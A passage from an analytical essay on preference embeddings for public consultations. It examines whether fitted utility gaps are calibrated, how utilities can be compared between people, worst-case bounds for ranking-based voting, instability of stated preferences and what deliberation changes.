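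Even the ratio takes repeated choices to estimate. If one person answered each comparison many times, the model would recover her utilities up to a constant added to all of them, according to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). But people in a consultation normally vote on a statement once. A bigger gap then always makes the one observed choice look more likely, so the best-fitting gap may be infinite, as *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out. In practice the smoothness of the model keeps gaps finite, so some of the size of each gap comes from how engineers built and trained the model.

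A preference embedding makes up for the shortage of votes by pooling people who write similar things, which changes what a gap means. Suppose 100 residents write almost the same anchor, and 73 of them prefer a new bus route to a new car park. The embedding puts all 100 at nearly the same point and fits a gap of about 1, a mild preference for the bus route. But all 100 might feel strongly, 73 for the bus route and 27 for the car park. The fitted gap reflects how well the anchor predicts the vote, and is only weak evidence of how much anyone cares. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related proof that pairwise choices from people who differ can't identify the distribution of preferences among them, and that rankings of at least three options are necessary.

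Near-unanimous choices cause a different problem. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would give both corrections about the same value. A county would have the same problem if nearly every resident wanted both clean drinking water and a tidier website.

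More fundamentally, the formula may not describe people's choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that analysts often fit it without knowing whether any set of scores could reproduce the true choice probabilities. No set of scores can do so if people prefer one project to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Blair and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that Bradley-Terry training pushes correctly ordered pairs apart by a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. Simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues provide some support. They generated choices from known utilities and measured the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes, ignoring direction, where 0 means the model has learned nothing about gap sizes and 1 means a perfect linear match. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored clearly above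 0. But the simulations assumed that stronger preferences produce more reliable choices, which is in doubt for real votes. The measure also needs true utilities, so nobody can compute it exactly on real data.

The argument works less well for the tuned encoder than for the projection, because the tuning sentences contained no information about how strongly anyone felt. In the opening example of the previous section, the tuned encoder's margin between the paraphrase of the participant's view and the reversal is 0.02. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a 50.5% chance that she prefers the paraphrase, when the real chance must be close to 100%. Cosine margins can't exceed 2, so the formula can never give more than 88%. Multiplying all the margins by a constant would raise that ceiling, but the margin between the paraphrase and the reversal would still be tiny compared with most others.

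### Comparing one person's gap with another's

Even if researchers measured all three residents' gaps perfectly, they could multiply all of Cam's utilities by 30 without changing any choice he would make, because his options would keep the same order and relative gaps. In map B, this rescaling would make Y the winner. Shah (2026) makes the same point about ballots in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*. Rescaling each voter's utilities separately leaves the rankings unchanged, so a common scale for different people has to come from something other than rankings.

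Economists have argued for almost a century about what could verify a comparison between two people's satisfaction. Lionel Robbins held in 1932 that no observation could. He accepted that people make such comparisons all the time. He also thought governments should generally treat people as if they had equal capacities for satisfaction, but he regarded equal capacity as an ethical assumption that economics couldn't confirm.

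John Harsanyi thought comparisons of utility between people had some factual basis. In 1955 he argued that people make them by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, and that human beings are similar enough for this to be informative. He also proved that if individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choices under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. This theorem is the best-known argument for a rule that sums, as k-median does, but it doesn't specify the weights.

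Amartya Sen took a position between the two. In 1970 he showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another, without comparing people, isn't enough to avoid Arrow's theorem, which says that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. He also argued that comparisons between people can be useful without being exact. In map A, Cam prefers Y by 1.0, and Ann and Ben each prefer X by 0.1, so Y wins as long as one unit for Cam is worth more than a fifth of a unit for them. In map B, X wins unless Cam's unit is worth more than 20 of theirs. Someone who knew only that people's units differ by less than a factor of three could accept both results.

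Sen's argument makes comparisons between people seem less of an obstacle than Robbins suggested, at least when the totals are far apart. But it helps the town only if each person's own gaps are right, and those gaps differ between the two maps.

Preference embeddings handle the problem by assuming that one distance formula fits everyone, so two people with the same anchor have the same utilities even if one cares much more about the issue. Shah describes a common alternative that rescales each voter's utilities to add up to one, giving every voter equal weight. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's answers by the spread of those answers. Both methods reduce the influence of people who report strong feelings about everything, whether they have those feelings or just tend to use the ends of the scale. Robbins would have said that choosing among these methods is an ethical decision, and that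 seems right. A county that used a map to choose projects would be making that decision when it chose the software.

### What the published figures can show

Blair and colleagues are open about the gap in their evidence. They say that they tested rankings within each participant, "not whether absolute distances are calibrated", and that direct verification is difficult because utility is latent. Their closest check uses the three surveys in which people rated statements from 0 to 6. They computed the Spearman correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarity of the person's text to the statement:

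| Survey | Ratings | Unchanged encoder | Tuned | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First abortion survey | 500 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Second abortion survey | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot personalisation | 1,100 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

These are real improvements, and on abortion the similarities clearly track what people said. But a Spearman correlation compares only ranks. If a person rates three statements 6, 5 and 0, a map gets a perfect score whether it puts them at distances 1, 2 and 3 or at 1, 1.1 and 9. So even a perfect correlation would not show that the distances are calibrated.

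There are other reasons to be cautious about the correlations. Like the projection's accuracy on votes, they may partly reflect which statements were popular with everybody. The 500 and 1,000 ratings also seem to include all 100 participants in each abortion survey, since the surveys had five and ten statements. If so, the projection's scores include people whose ratings helped to train it. And Blair and colleagues correlated ratings with cosine similarity, whereas the ideal-point model uses distance.

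Researchers could run a better check on the same public data. For each participant held out of training, they could plot ratings against squared distances and see whether a one-point difference in rating corresponds to the same difference in squared distance at both ends of the scale. This would treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, which is doubtful, but it could at least detect a badly stretched map.

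The votes also leave it unclear whether distance is the right thing to measure. Blair and colleagues tried replacing it with an inner product, which gives a statement a higher score the further it lies in the direction a person leans. Accuracy on real votes was 77.9%, against 77.6% for distance and 77.0% for a version with separate projections for people and statements. Models with such similar accuracy can still assign very different utilities. For the imaginary resident at (1, 1) in the first section, help with starter homes scores seven units higher than public housing on every farm under distance, but three units lower under an inner product.

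On the hard triplets, distance scored higher, 81.1% against 73.3%. This is some evidence for distance, but only on artificial sentences. To distinguish the models properly, researchers would need votes on moderate and extreme versions of the same proposal from people who lean towards it.

### How the number of dimensions affects the gaps

Adding dimensions makes the rankings easier to fit, but it also lets the gaps take almost any size. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) describes a simple way to fit any set of rankings exactly. Each voter gets a separate axis and is placed at some large distance $c$ along it. Each option's coordinate on a voter's axis is minus the rank that voter gives it.

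In their example, two voters rank five options, and $c$ is 10. The first voter's distances to her five options, from favourite to least favourite, are 11.7, 12.0, 13.9, 14.1 and 15.3. The order is correct, but the gap between her second and third choices is more than five times the gap between her first and second. That difference comes from the other voter's ranking of the same options, not from anything on her ballot. If $c$ is 100 instead, the four gaps are all between 0.9 and 1.1, yet both maps have perfect triplet accuracy.

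Zeitlin and Coupette prove that such exact fits exist under a family of distance formulas, including straight-line distance and city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each axis. The choice of formula affects utilities. A proposal three units away on one axis is farther by straight-line distance than a proposal two units away on each of two axes (3.0 against 2.8), but closer by city-block distance (3 against 4). A perfect fit in a large enough space can't show which formula people's utilities follow.

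With fewer dimensions, the gaps can vary less, but the map starts to get the order of people's preferences wrong. Suppose Ann ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X and Cam ranks them Z, X, Y. Each project is somebody's last choice. But on a line, the middle project can't be anyone's last choice, because one of the outer two is always farther away. So a one-dimensional map must get at least one of the nine pairwise preferences wrong, an error of at least 11%. The same kind of cycle with four people and four projects can't fit on a two-dimensional map.

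Larger agendas make this worse. Ten proposals on a flat map can produce at most 916 different rankings, out of about 3.6 million possible. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* shows that when there are few dimensions compared with the numbers of people and options, almost no full set of random rankings fits exactly. Real opinions are more structured than random rankings, but Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work that finds low-dimensional models based on straight-line distance a poor fit even for political data, where they have been used longest.

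Blair and colleagues find that accuracy levels off at twenty dimensions, which is more than enough to fit any rankings of ten proposals. For a shortlist of that size, the problem is more likely to be arbitrary distances than too few dimensions.

### The worst case from rankings alone

An organiser might therefore prefer to ignore the distances and use only rankings. Researchers in computational social choice have worked out how much she could lose by doing so. They assume that voters and options lie in a common space, that each voter ranks options from nearest to farthest, and that the voting rule receives only the rankings. The distortion of a rule is the worst possible ratio of the voters' total distance from the option it chooses to their total distance from the best option.

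Shah gives an example with two voters who disagree about two options that are two units apart. If the first voter stands at her favourite and the second stands halfway between the options, the first voter's favourite has a total distance of 1 and the other option has a total of 3. If instead the second voter stands at her favourite and the first stands halfway, the totals reverse but the ballots stay the same. Whichever option a rule picks could therefore have three times the total distance of the other. Tossing a coin gives an expected total of 2 in either case, which is better than the possible 3 from always picking the same option.

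The current bounds, for any number of voters and options, are these:

| What the rule sees | Kind of rule | Lowest distortion it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | No randomness | 3 |
| Full rankings | Lottery over any number of options | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| Full rankings | Lottery over two options | Slightly below 3 at present, and never below 7/3 |
| Share of voters preferring each option in every pair | Any lottery | 3 |
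| Only which option wins each pair | Any lottery | 4 |

The 2.1248 comes from *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026), which nearly closes a question that had been open for about a decade. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proves the result for two options. The motive was practical, because a lottery over many options may include some that most voters find unacceptable, and it is hard to explain and audit. But the improvement on 3 is far too small to matter in practice. The last two rows are from *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026).

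For a public decision, the most useful result is probably the plain distortion bound of 3. Plurality Veto achieves it and is simple enough to run by hand. Each option starts with one point for every first-choice vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite option that still has any, and the last option with points wins. According to Cai and colleagues, a rule with a distortion of 3 for the average voter also has a distortion of at most 5 for the farthest voter, whose distance k-center minimizes.

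This way of thinking favours X for Ann, Ben and Cam. If the town builds X, the total distance can be at most twice that of Y, which happens when Ann and Ben are halfway between the projects and Cam is exactly at Y. If the town relies on map A and builds Y, the total could be five times that of X, with Cam halfway between the projects and the other two at X. An organiser needs to be quite confident in map A's distances to take that risk.

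But the guarantee depends on the voters' true rankings, and a consultation with votes on 3% of the statements would have to predict most of those rankings. It also assumes that everyone's costs are distances in one common space, which makes one person's costs comparable with another's. Cai and colleagues note that without this assumption, the worst case has no limit. Shah reports that if we instead assume each voter's utilities add up to one, the worst-case loss under the best non-random rule grows with the square of the number of options. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), comparisons can't identify exactly which option gives people the most utility, but they may be enough to find a fairly good one.

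### Tests of calibration

Because utility is latent, every test has to link it to something people do. The main candidates check different things:

| Test | What it could check | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out agreement rates | Whether distance predicts the chance that someone agrees | People need the same level of utility before they click "agree" |
| Choices between lotteries | Gaps within one person | People understand probabilities and maximise expected utility |
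| A vote budget | Gaps within one person, across several decisions | People spend honestly, and a point is worth the same to everyone if analysts compare people |
| Anchoring vignettes | Whether people use a rating scale in the same way | Everyone sees the described case alike and judges their own case by the same standard |
| Response times | Gaps within one person, roughly | Faster answers mean stronger preferences |

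Held-out agreement rates are the easiest check to run, since platforms already have the votes. Researchers would set some votes aside, predict the chance of agreement for each, and check that people agreed about 80% of the time where the prediction was 80%. They should check each group separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The rise in approval across Blair and colleagues' five similarity bands is a rough version of this test for the unchanged encoders. Passing the full test would show that the map predicts votes well, which is useful, but not that its distances measure utility, because a resident clicks "agree" once whether she mildly likes an idea or has wanted it for twenty years.

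Lotteries come closest to testing the gaps themselves. Suppose a third project, Z, is at distance 3 from Ann, and her utility falls in proportion to distance. A researcher offers her a choice between Y for certain and a gamble that gives X with probability $p$ and Z otherwise. Map A puts Y almost level with X, so Ann should accept the gamble only if $p$ is above 95%. Map B puts Y halfway between X and Z, so she should accept if $p$ is above 50%. If her utility falls with squared distance, the thresholds become 97% and 63%. With a few questions like this, the researcher could tell which map fits Ann better, and with enough people might also distinguish distance from squared distance. But Ann may dislike gambling with her town's budget, and her answers would then mix her attitude to risk with the strength of her preferences. Her answers also wouldn't show how her gaps compare with Cam's.

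Whitfill and Slocum tried something similar to a vote budget by asking raters how much they would pay, out of a fixed total, to replace one chatbot answer with a better one. They collected over 25,000 judgments, and raters said that naming an amount took only about 6 to 10% longer than picking a winner. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices alone. Some of that gap may come from a difference in units, since the Bradley-Terry model wasn't trained on amounts of money, but the amounts also weren't distributed as Bradley-Terry implies. The raters didn't actually pay, and in a town with rich and poor residents, real money would be a bad measure of utility because a dollar means less to someone who has plenty.

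A budget of points avoids the problem of wealth. Each resident might have 100 points to divide among ten decisions, and the results would support the map if people spent the most points where it showed the largest gaps. If the points affected the outcome, some residents would move them away from decisions they expected to win easily. Equal budgets also give someone who cares deeply about all ten decisions the same influence as someone who cares about none. That may well be fair, but it is Robbins's ethical assumption again, so a budget can't test whether the map's comparisons between people are correct.

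Anchoring vignettes, which are unrelated to anchor texts, at least address differences between people in how they use a scale. A survey might describe a fictional resident whose trip to work becomes 25 minutes longer when her bus stop closes, and ask how much this matters to her on a scale from 0 to 6. If Cam says 3 and Ann says 5, an analyst would treat Cam's 3 on other questions as roughly equal to Ann's 5. This works best for experiences that most people judge alike. On a contested issue such as bus service, people may actually disagree about how much the resident has lost, and the correction would then remove a real difference of opinion.

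Software can record response times without asking people anything extra. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, a model that used them needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry. But they were close to useless on real judgments of chatbot answers from 227 crowdworkers. Their correlation with how far raters agreed, which stood in for strength of preference, was −0.05, or −0.08 when comparing each rater only with themselves. They correlated much more strongly with the length of the text, at 0.47. In a public consultation, slow answers might come from older residents, people on old phones or people reading in a second language, and a map that treated slow answers as weak preferences would systematically understate how strongly those groups feel.

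Agreement between raters worked better in the same study, raising accuracy on an outside benchmark by 3 points. But it would be a poor substitute in politics, where people can split evenly on a question such as abortion because both sides feel strongly.

Nobody seems to have published any of the more demanding tests on a preference embedding. A reasonable start would be to give a few hundred participants in a real consultation some lottery questions and a budget of points to allocate, then compare both sets of answers with the distances on the map. The researchers would need to repeat some questions a few weeks later, because people's answers change over time, which limits how closely any map can match them. If the lotteries and the budgets agreed with each other but not with the map, that would be strong evidence against adding up its distances. If all three agreed, organisers would have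 good grounds for trusting the distances for each person taken separately, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each person.

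## How stated preferences differ from considered judgment

Even a map that reproduced every vote and had perfectly calibrated distances would show only stated preferences, which can fall short of considered judgment in several ways. Take a resident who votes for widening a congested road over starting a bus route. She may not know that the bus would cost a tenth as much, and she may have spent four seconds on the question. Her vote doesn't show whether she was thinking of her own commute or of ambulances stuck in traffic, so nobody can tell whether a bus lane open to ambulances would change her mind. It also doesn't show whether she would give up her view at the first objection or hold it for life. She may also have wanted an option that wasn't on the list, such as different school hours.

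A person might vote the same way after learning the facts and thinking the issue over. To find out how often people change their answers, researchers have asked the same people the same questions again, sometimes after a discussion and sometimes after a few days without one.

### The same question on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons were repeated in every session, three that the researchers expected to be easy and three that they expected to divide people. The software shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make repeats harder to recognise.

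In one of the divisive comparisons, patient A would gain 10 years of life from a transplant and patient B would gain 20. But A had waited five years and B three, and only A had an elderly dependant. A was underweight and B was obese. After the transplant, A could work 20 hours a week and B could work 40. Choices split 53% to 47% in favour of A.

| | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 30 | 82 |
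| People with enough answers to analyse | 19 | 52 |
| Stability on the easy comparisons | 99% | 99% |
| Stability on the harder comparisons | 90–95% | 86–88% |
| Agreement between models of one person's different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Agreement between models of different people | 75% | 73% |
| Agreement between models of a fixed rule | 88% | 89% |

Stability is the share of times a participant made her most frequent choice, so it can't fall below 50%. According to the abstract, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time, but the range in the detailed results is 10 to 14% for the four comparisons that really divided participants. Only five of the 52 people in Study Two were perfectly stable on all six comparisons.

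These rates understate the problem for a platform that asks only once, because the one answer it collects may be one the person doesn't usually give. Based on the published averages and spreads, two answers by the same person to a divisive comparison in Study Two would differ about one time in five, so a map that perfectly reproduced the first answers would get about a fifth of the second answers wrong.

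The last three rows of the table concern whole patterns of choice. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. Sixty answers can't determine a model exactly, so some predictions would differ even if nobody changed. To estimate how many, the researchers fitted models to answers generated from a fixed rule, and those models matched about 88% of the time. The gap of seven to nine points suggests that people were changing how they decided, or at least applying their standards less consistently than a rule would.

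People probably agree with themselves more than with strangers by a wider margin than Boerstler and colleagues measured. They found only a small difference, which they call surprising, but their models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Those models were therefore less noisy than the single-session models used to compare people with themselves, which likely made the difference look smaller.

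In the comparison above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice, compared with 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so haste doesn't seem to be the main cause of the changes. Changes were more common when a participant's other answers implied that she valued the two patients almost equally. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can alternate between them without being inconsistent, but a map that recorded her first answer as a preference would misrepresent her.

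Both samples were small, and the participants were mostly Americans with no stake in the outcome. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, found similar rates. Its 404 participants, who each completed three to five sessions, changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6 to 20% of the time. Some gradually relied on fewer features of the patients. They could have been tired or working out what mattered to them, and their choices alone don't show which. A platform should probably ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if it came from reflection.

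### Opinions that people form while answering

Political scientists noticed the same instability long before preference embeddings existed. Philip Converse studied interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported in 1964 that, on a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the answers looked as if a small group held firm views and a large group chose at random. Converse later called the random answers "non-attitudes".

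John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a different explanation in 1992. They argued that most people hold many conflicting considerations about an issue and answer survey questions from whichever ones come to mind. A resident who has just sat in traffic thinks of the road, and the next day, after paying her taxes, she thinks of the cost. Her opinions are real on both days, but she has no settled position for the survey to uncover.

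The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that how people are asked for a preference can also reverse it. They offered people pairs of bets, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

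These findings call for different changes to the map. If Converse is right about a resident, the map should have no point for her on that issue. If Zaller and Feldman are right, her point should be a region, and asking her on several days would help to find its centre. Lichtenstein and Slovic's result is harder to accommodate, because asking again in the same way would only repeat the bias. A resident might vote for a modest, safe project over an ambitious one but give the ambitious project more points when dividing a budget, so her place on the map would depend on which method was used to build it.

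### Reasons and strength of commitment

People who give the same answer can also have different reasons for it. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Most thought time on the waiting list should count. Some took it as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others thought it fair to serve people in order. If doctors learned that waiting time is a poor indicator of urgency, the first group would have a reason to change their answers and the third would not. An embedding that placed all of them at the same point would not represent this difference.

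Explaining their reasons sometimes changed people's opinions. Four of the 20 interviewees revised something they had said earlier in the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then started using it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments.

A forced choice conceals whether someone is conflicted or indifferent, a distinction Flanigan and Si (2026) draw in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone asked whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or 1,000 strangers may have strong reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Someone asked to choose between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has no reason to care. Both might answer at random, and the standard choice model would assign both a utility gap near zero. The difference matters to a council because the indifferent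 person will accept either outcome, while the conflicted person may feel that either one is a serious loss.

### What deliberation changes

A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is designed to measure considered judgment directly. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), organisers first survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts before being surveyed again. Organisers held more than 50 of these polls in person between 1990 and 2017, and Stanford's online platform hosted dozens more from 2018 to 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026).

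*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses two online polls that Stanford and Meta ran together. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed safety and governance in virtual worlds. In 2023, 1,529 people in four countries discussed generative AI. Participants joined up to four sessions in small groups, where an automated moderator limited each turn to 45 seconds. Control groups of 6,101 and 1,094 people filled in the same surveys without a briefing or discussion. Everyone rated proposals from 0 to 10 or answered "no opinion".

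| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people still in the same order | 62% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Questions on which opinions became more spread out | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| "No opinion" before | 7.3% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| "No opinion" after | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 8.2% |

The first row expresses Kendall's rank correlation as a percentage. When two participants are compared, it shows how often the one who supported a proposal more in the first survey also supported it more in the second, for the median question. If the two surveys were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

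Deliberation changed how people ranked relative to one another more than the control condition did on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. It also helped people form opinions and sometimes drove them further apart. But around a third of pairs of people switched order even in the control groups, where they just answered the survey twice, and deliberation added only about three percentage points. Some of the switching in the control groups comes from people who gave equal ratings in one survey and whom the researchers had to order arbitrarily. The rest suggests that much of the apparent opinion change after a deliberative poll would have happened anyway.

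A smaller experiment measured how much individuals changed their views. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and assumptions. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Between the first and last surveys, people's views moved by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, whether they had used the chatbot, answered in writing or watched the video.

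The average opinion moved much less than individual opinions did, because many of the individual changes cancelled out. It fell by about a third of a point on facial recognition and on work requirements for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and hardly changed on public broadcasting. A map of initial opinions could therefore match the group's average after discussion fairly well and still be wrong about many of its members.

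### Why a changed mind may not be a better one

In the same experiment, 17% of the people who watched the video had changed their rating by the end, though nothing in the video gave them a reason to. The figure was 23% after written reflection and 30% after the chatbot, so more than half of the changes in the chatbot group might have happened without it. Li and colleagues say they don't treat a change of belief as good or bad in itself, since it could come from weighing other perspectives or from the AI steering people.

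Reflection can also entrench a view. People who reflected in writing rated their understanding of the policy lower than the control group did, which may be a healthy correction, but their positions became slightly more extreme. This complicates the proposal to improve preference embeddings by encouraging participants to write more, because a longer anchor gives the software more information about a person, but writing it may change her position.

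A participant's opinion after deliberation can also depend on who else is in the room. Goyal and colleagues studied a 2021 event in which 617 participants from 38 US colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in randomly assigned rooms. They had a language model score each statement from 0 for opposition to 2 for support. When the average score in a room was one point higher, opinions there moved about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a 0 to 10 scale. Even people who said nothing on the topic moved 1.2 points further. The event had no control group, and the briefing might have changed people's minds before they spoke. Still, a participant might have left a different room with a different opinion, and it isn't obvious which opinion would be her considered judgment.

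The link was stronger when people justified their statements well, but this may not show that they responded to good reasons. The justification score depended on whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid story about one neighbour can persuade people even when it is misleading.

Better evidence would combine several measures. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists some candidates, including gains in knowledge and the coherence of people's preferences. It would also help to know whether people still hold the new view a month later, and whether groups given the same briefing in separate rooms end up closer in opinion than they began. If the groups move apart depending on who happened to speak, the opinions formed in discussion depend heavily on chance.

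Considered judgment may also have no single correct value. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a deliberative poll describes a hypothetical public with more information and more discussion than the real one has. A defender of preference embeddings could reply that omitting judgments residents haven't yet formed doesn't make an embedding inaccurate. That seems right, but it also means that an official who uses the embedding to say what residents would want on reflection is claiming to know the result of a process that never took place.

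### Options that nobody offered

The questions discussed so far have fixed answers. Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that limiting people to such answers can do more damage than any error in recording them. Their example is San Francisco, where from 2011 families ranked the public schools they wanted and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy the rankings as efficiently as possible. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access, but by 2018 its board had voted to redesign the system after widespread complaints from families and clear evidence that it wasn't meeting those goals.

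Robertson and Salehi identify three assumptions behind the system. The first was that families had fixed preferences among schools, but parents had 72 elementary schools to research and relied heavily on other parents' advice. The second was that the rankings contained everything that mattered, but a family without a car could rule out a good school because no school bus went there. The third was that satisfying the rankings was good for the city, but schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

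The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted the district to create strong programmes in poorly resourced neighbourhoods, a preference that parents could not express by ranking existing schools. A perfect preference map of those rankings would have shown which distant school each family disliked least, and officials might have read this as support for sending children across the city.

A preference embedding doesn't need a fixed list of options. Blair and colleagues developed theirs for systems in which people write what they think instead of voting on predetermined options. A parent could write that she wants a good school in her own neighbourhood, and the embedding would include her sentence. This improves on rankings and answers the narrowest version of the objection.

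Letting participants write their own statements solves only part of the problem. The organisers still choose the question and decide which statements become proposals. If the embedding learned its axes from votes on existing schools, it may have no axis for building new programmes, and it would place a parent's request for one near whatever it most resembles on the other axes. Revel and Pénigaud add that platforms such as Polis allow a wider range of answers but ask participants to reflect only minimally, whereas deliberative polls ask for more reflection but allow a narrower range of answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want. A parent who has never seen a well-funded school nearby may not think to ask for one, even when free to write anything.

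Some preferences don't fit a map because they concern a whole set of decisions. A resident might want road repairs spread fairly across the county. Her support for repairing a particular road then depends on which others the county repairs. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest preferences of this kind can't be detected from comparisons between individual cases. The ideal-point model has the same limitation, since it gives each statement a utility that doesn't depend on what else the county chooses. The resident could explain her view in one sentence of free text, but the software would turn that sentence into a point and lose the fact that her support depends on the other repairs.

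Both papers suggest asking about priorities directly. Families could weight factors such as distance from home or language programmes, and people could describe in words how a rule should behave before they compare cases. Robertson and Salehi add that the community should discuss which factors to include, because a list of factors can be as restrictive as a list of schools.

### Treating a position as a draft

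A platform can reduce this harm by treating each inferred position as a guess that the person may correct. It would first have to show her the guess in a form she can judge. Twenty coordinates would mean nothing to her, but she could easily check a prediction that she would choose the bus route over the car park.

Asking people to confirm a choice immediately after making it probably achieves little. The only relevant test seems to be part of Boerstler and colleagues' second study. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the divisive comparisons, where they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time over the two weeks. The window may have caught accidental selections, but it didn't make people reconsider. It also asked them about their own choices, and people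 might respond differently to a guess made by software.

Participants might accept a predicted preference because it is already on the screen. A platform could measure this by showing the prediction to a random half of participants and asking the other half the same question without it. If the first half agreed with the predictions noticeably more often, their confirmations would partly reflect the platform's influence. Waiting a few days and providing arguments on both sides before asking would make the check more demanding, but the platform would lose participants. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, only 35% of participants answered everything.

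Corrections would also improve the map for other people. A projection can be learned from a few dozen comparisons, so ten residents who each checked five predictions could improve the map noticeably.

The platform should also record its uncertainty. If the model gives a resident a 62% chance of preferring the bus route, storing this as a vote for the bus discards the 38% chance that she doesn't prefer it. The percentage can also be ambiguous, since a figure near 50% could mean that she is torn, that she doesn't care, or that the software has no information about her. A platform could let residents report that they are torn or indifferent, and separately record when it lacks information. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, so offering these options might save time.

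When a text is too short to support a prediction of the writer's position, as often happens on Polis, the position should stay blank. People who write little, or who write in a second language, would have blank positions more often, and the remaining positions would make the consultation look more reliable than it was. Organisers would need to publish how many positions are blank in each group and put the question directly to some of the people whose positions are blank.

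Positions should expire too. In the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. In three of four tests, errors increased as more questions passed since training for participants whose answers and decision patterns were both unstable. The increase was smaller for other participants. The study lasted only two weeks, so a county can't use it to decide whether a position should last three months or two years. An event might be a better trigger for expiry than a date. For example, if engineers double the cost estimate for the road, every position on the road from before the announcement is out of date.

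Nobody seems to have tested these steps together on a preference embedding. Even if they worked, a corrected prediction would only be a more accurate stated preference. A resident also can't check 4,000 predictions. She could check ten, but confirming her views on ten shortlisted proposals is more or less voting on them, so the predictions would save her very little work.

### The comparison with ballots

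One objection is that if unreflective preferences disqualify a preference map, they should disqualify a referendum too, since voters don't have to study or reflect before they vote either. Converse found non-attitudes among ordinary citizens, some of whom presumably went on to vote. Election officials don't check whether voters have read the proposal or would vote the same way next week.

The difference between stated preference and considered judgment is a problem for ballots as well as preference embeddings, so it can't show by itself that embeddings are worse. The result of a close referendum on an obscure question may well depend on answers that many voters would change a week later.

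Voting gives people more opportunity to reflect than having their preferences inferred from comments. A voter knows in advance which question she will answer, when, and what will follow from it. She can hear the arguments during the campaign, and she can leave the question blank. Someone who types a comment about traffic into a consultation may not know that software will use it to estimate her view on a bus route that nobody has proposed yet, in which case she can't prepare. A ballot is also the voter's own act, whatever she thought beforehand, which matters for whether it may bind her.

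A perfect map of votes on the final proposals would remove most of the difference between stated preferences and considered judgment, but the platform would have to hold those votes first. Preference embeddings are most useful for proposals that nobody has voted on, which are also the ones people have had the least chance to think about.

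## Using opinion maps to understand what people think

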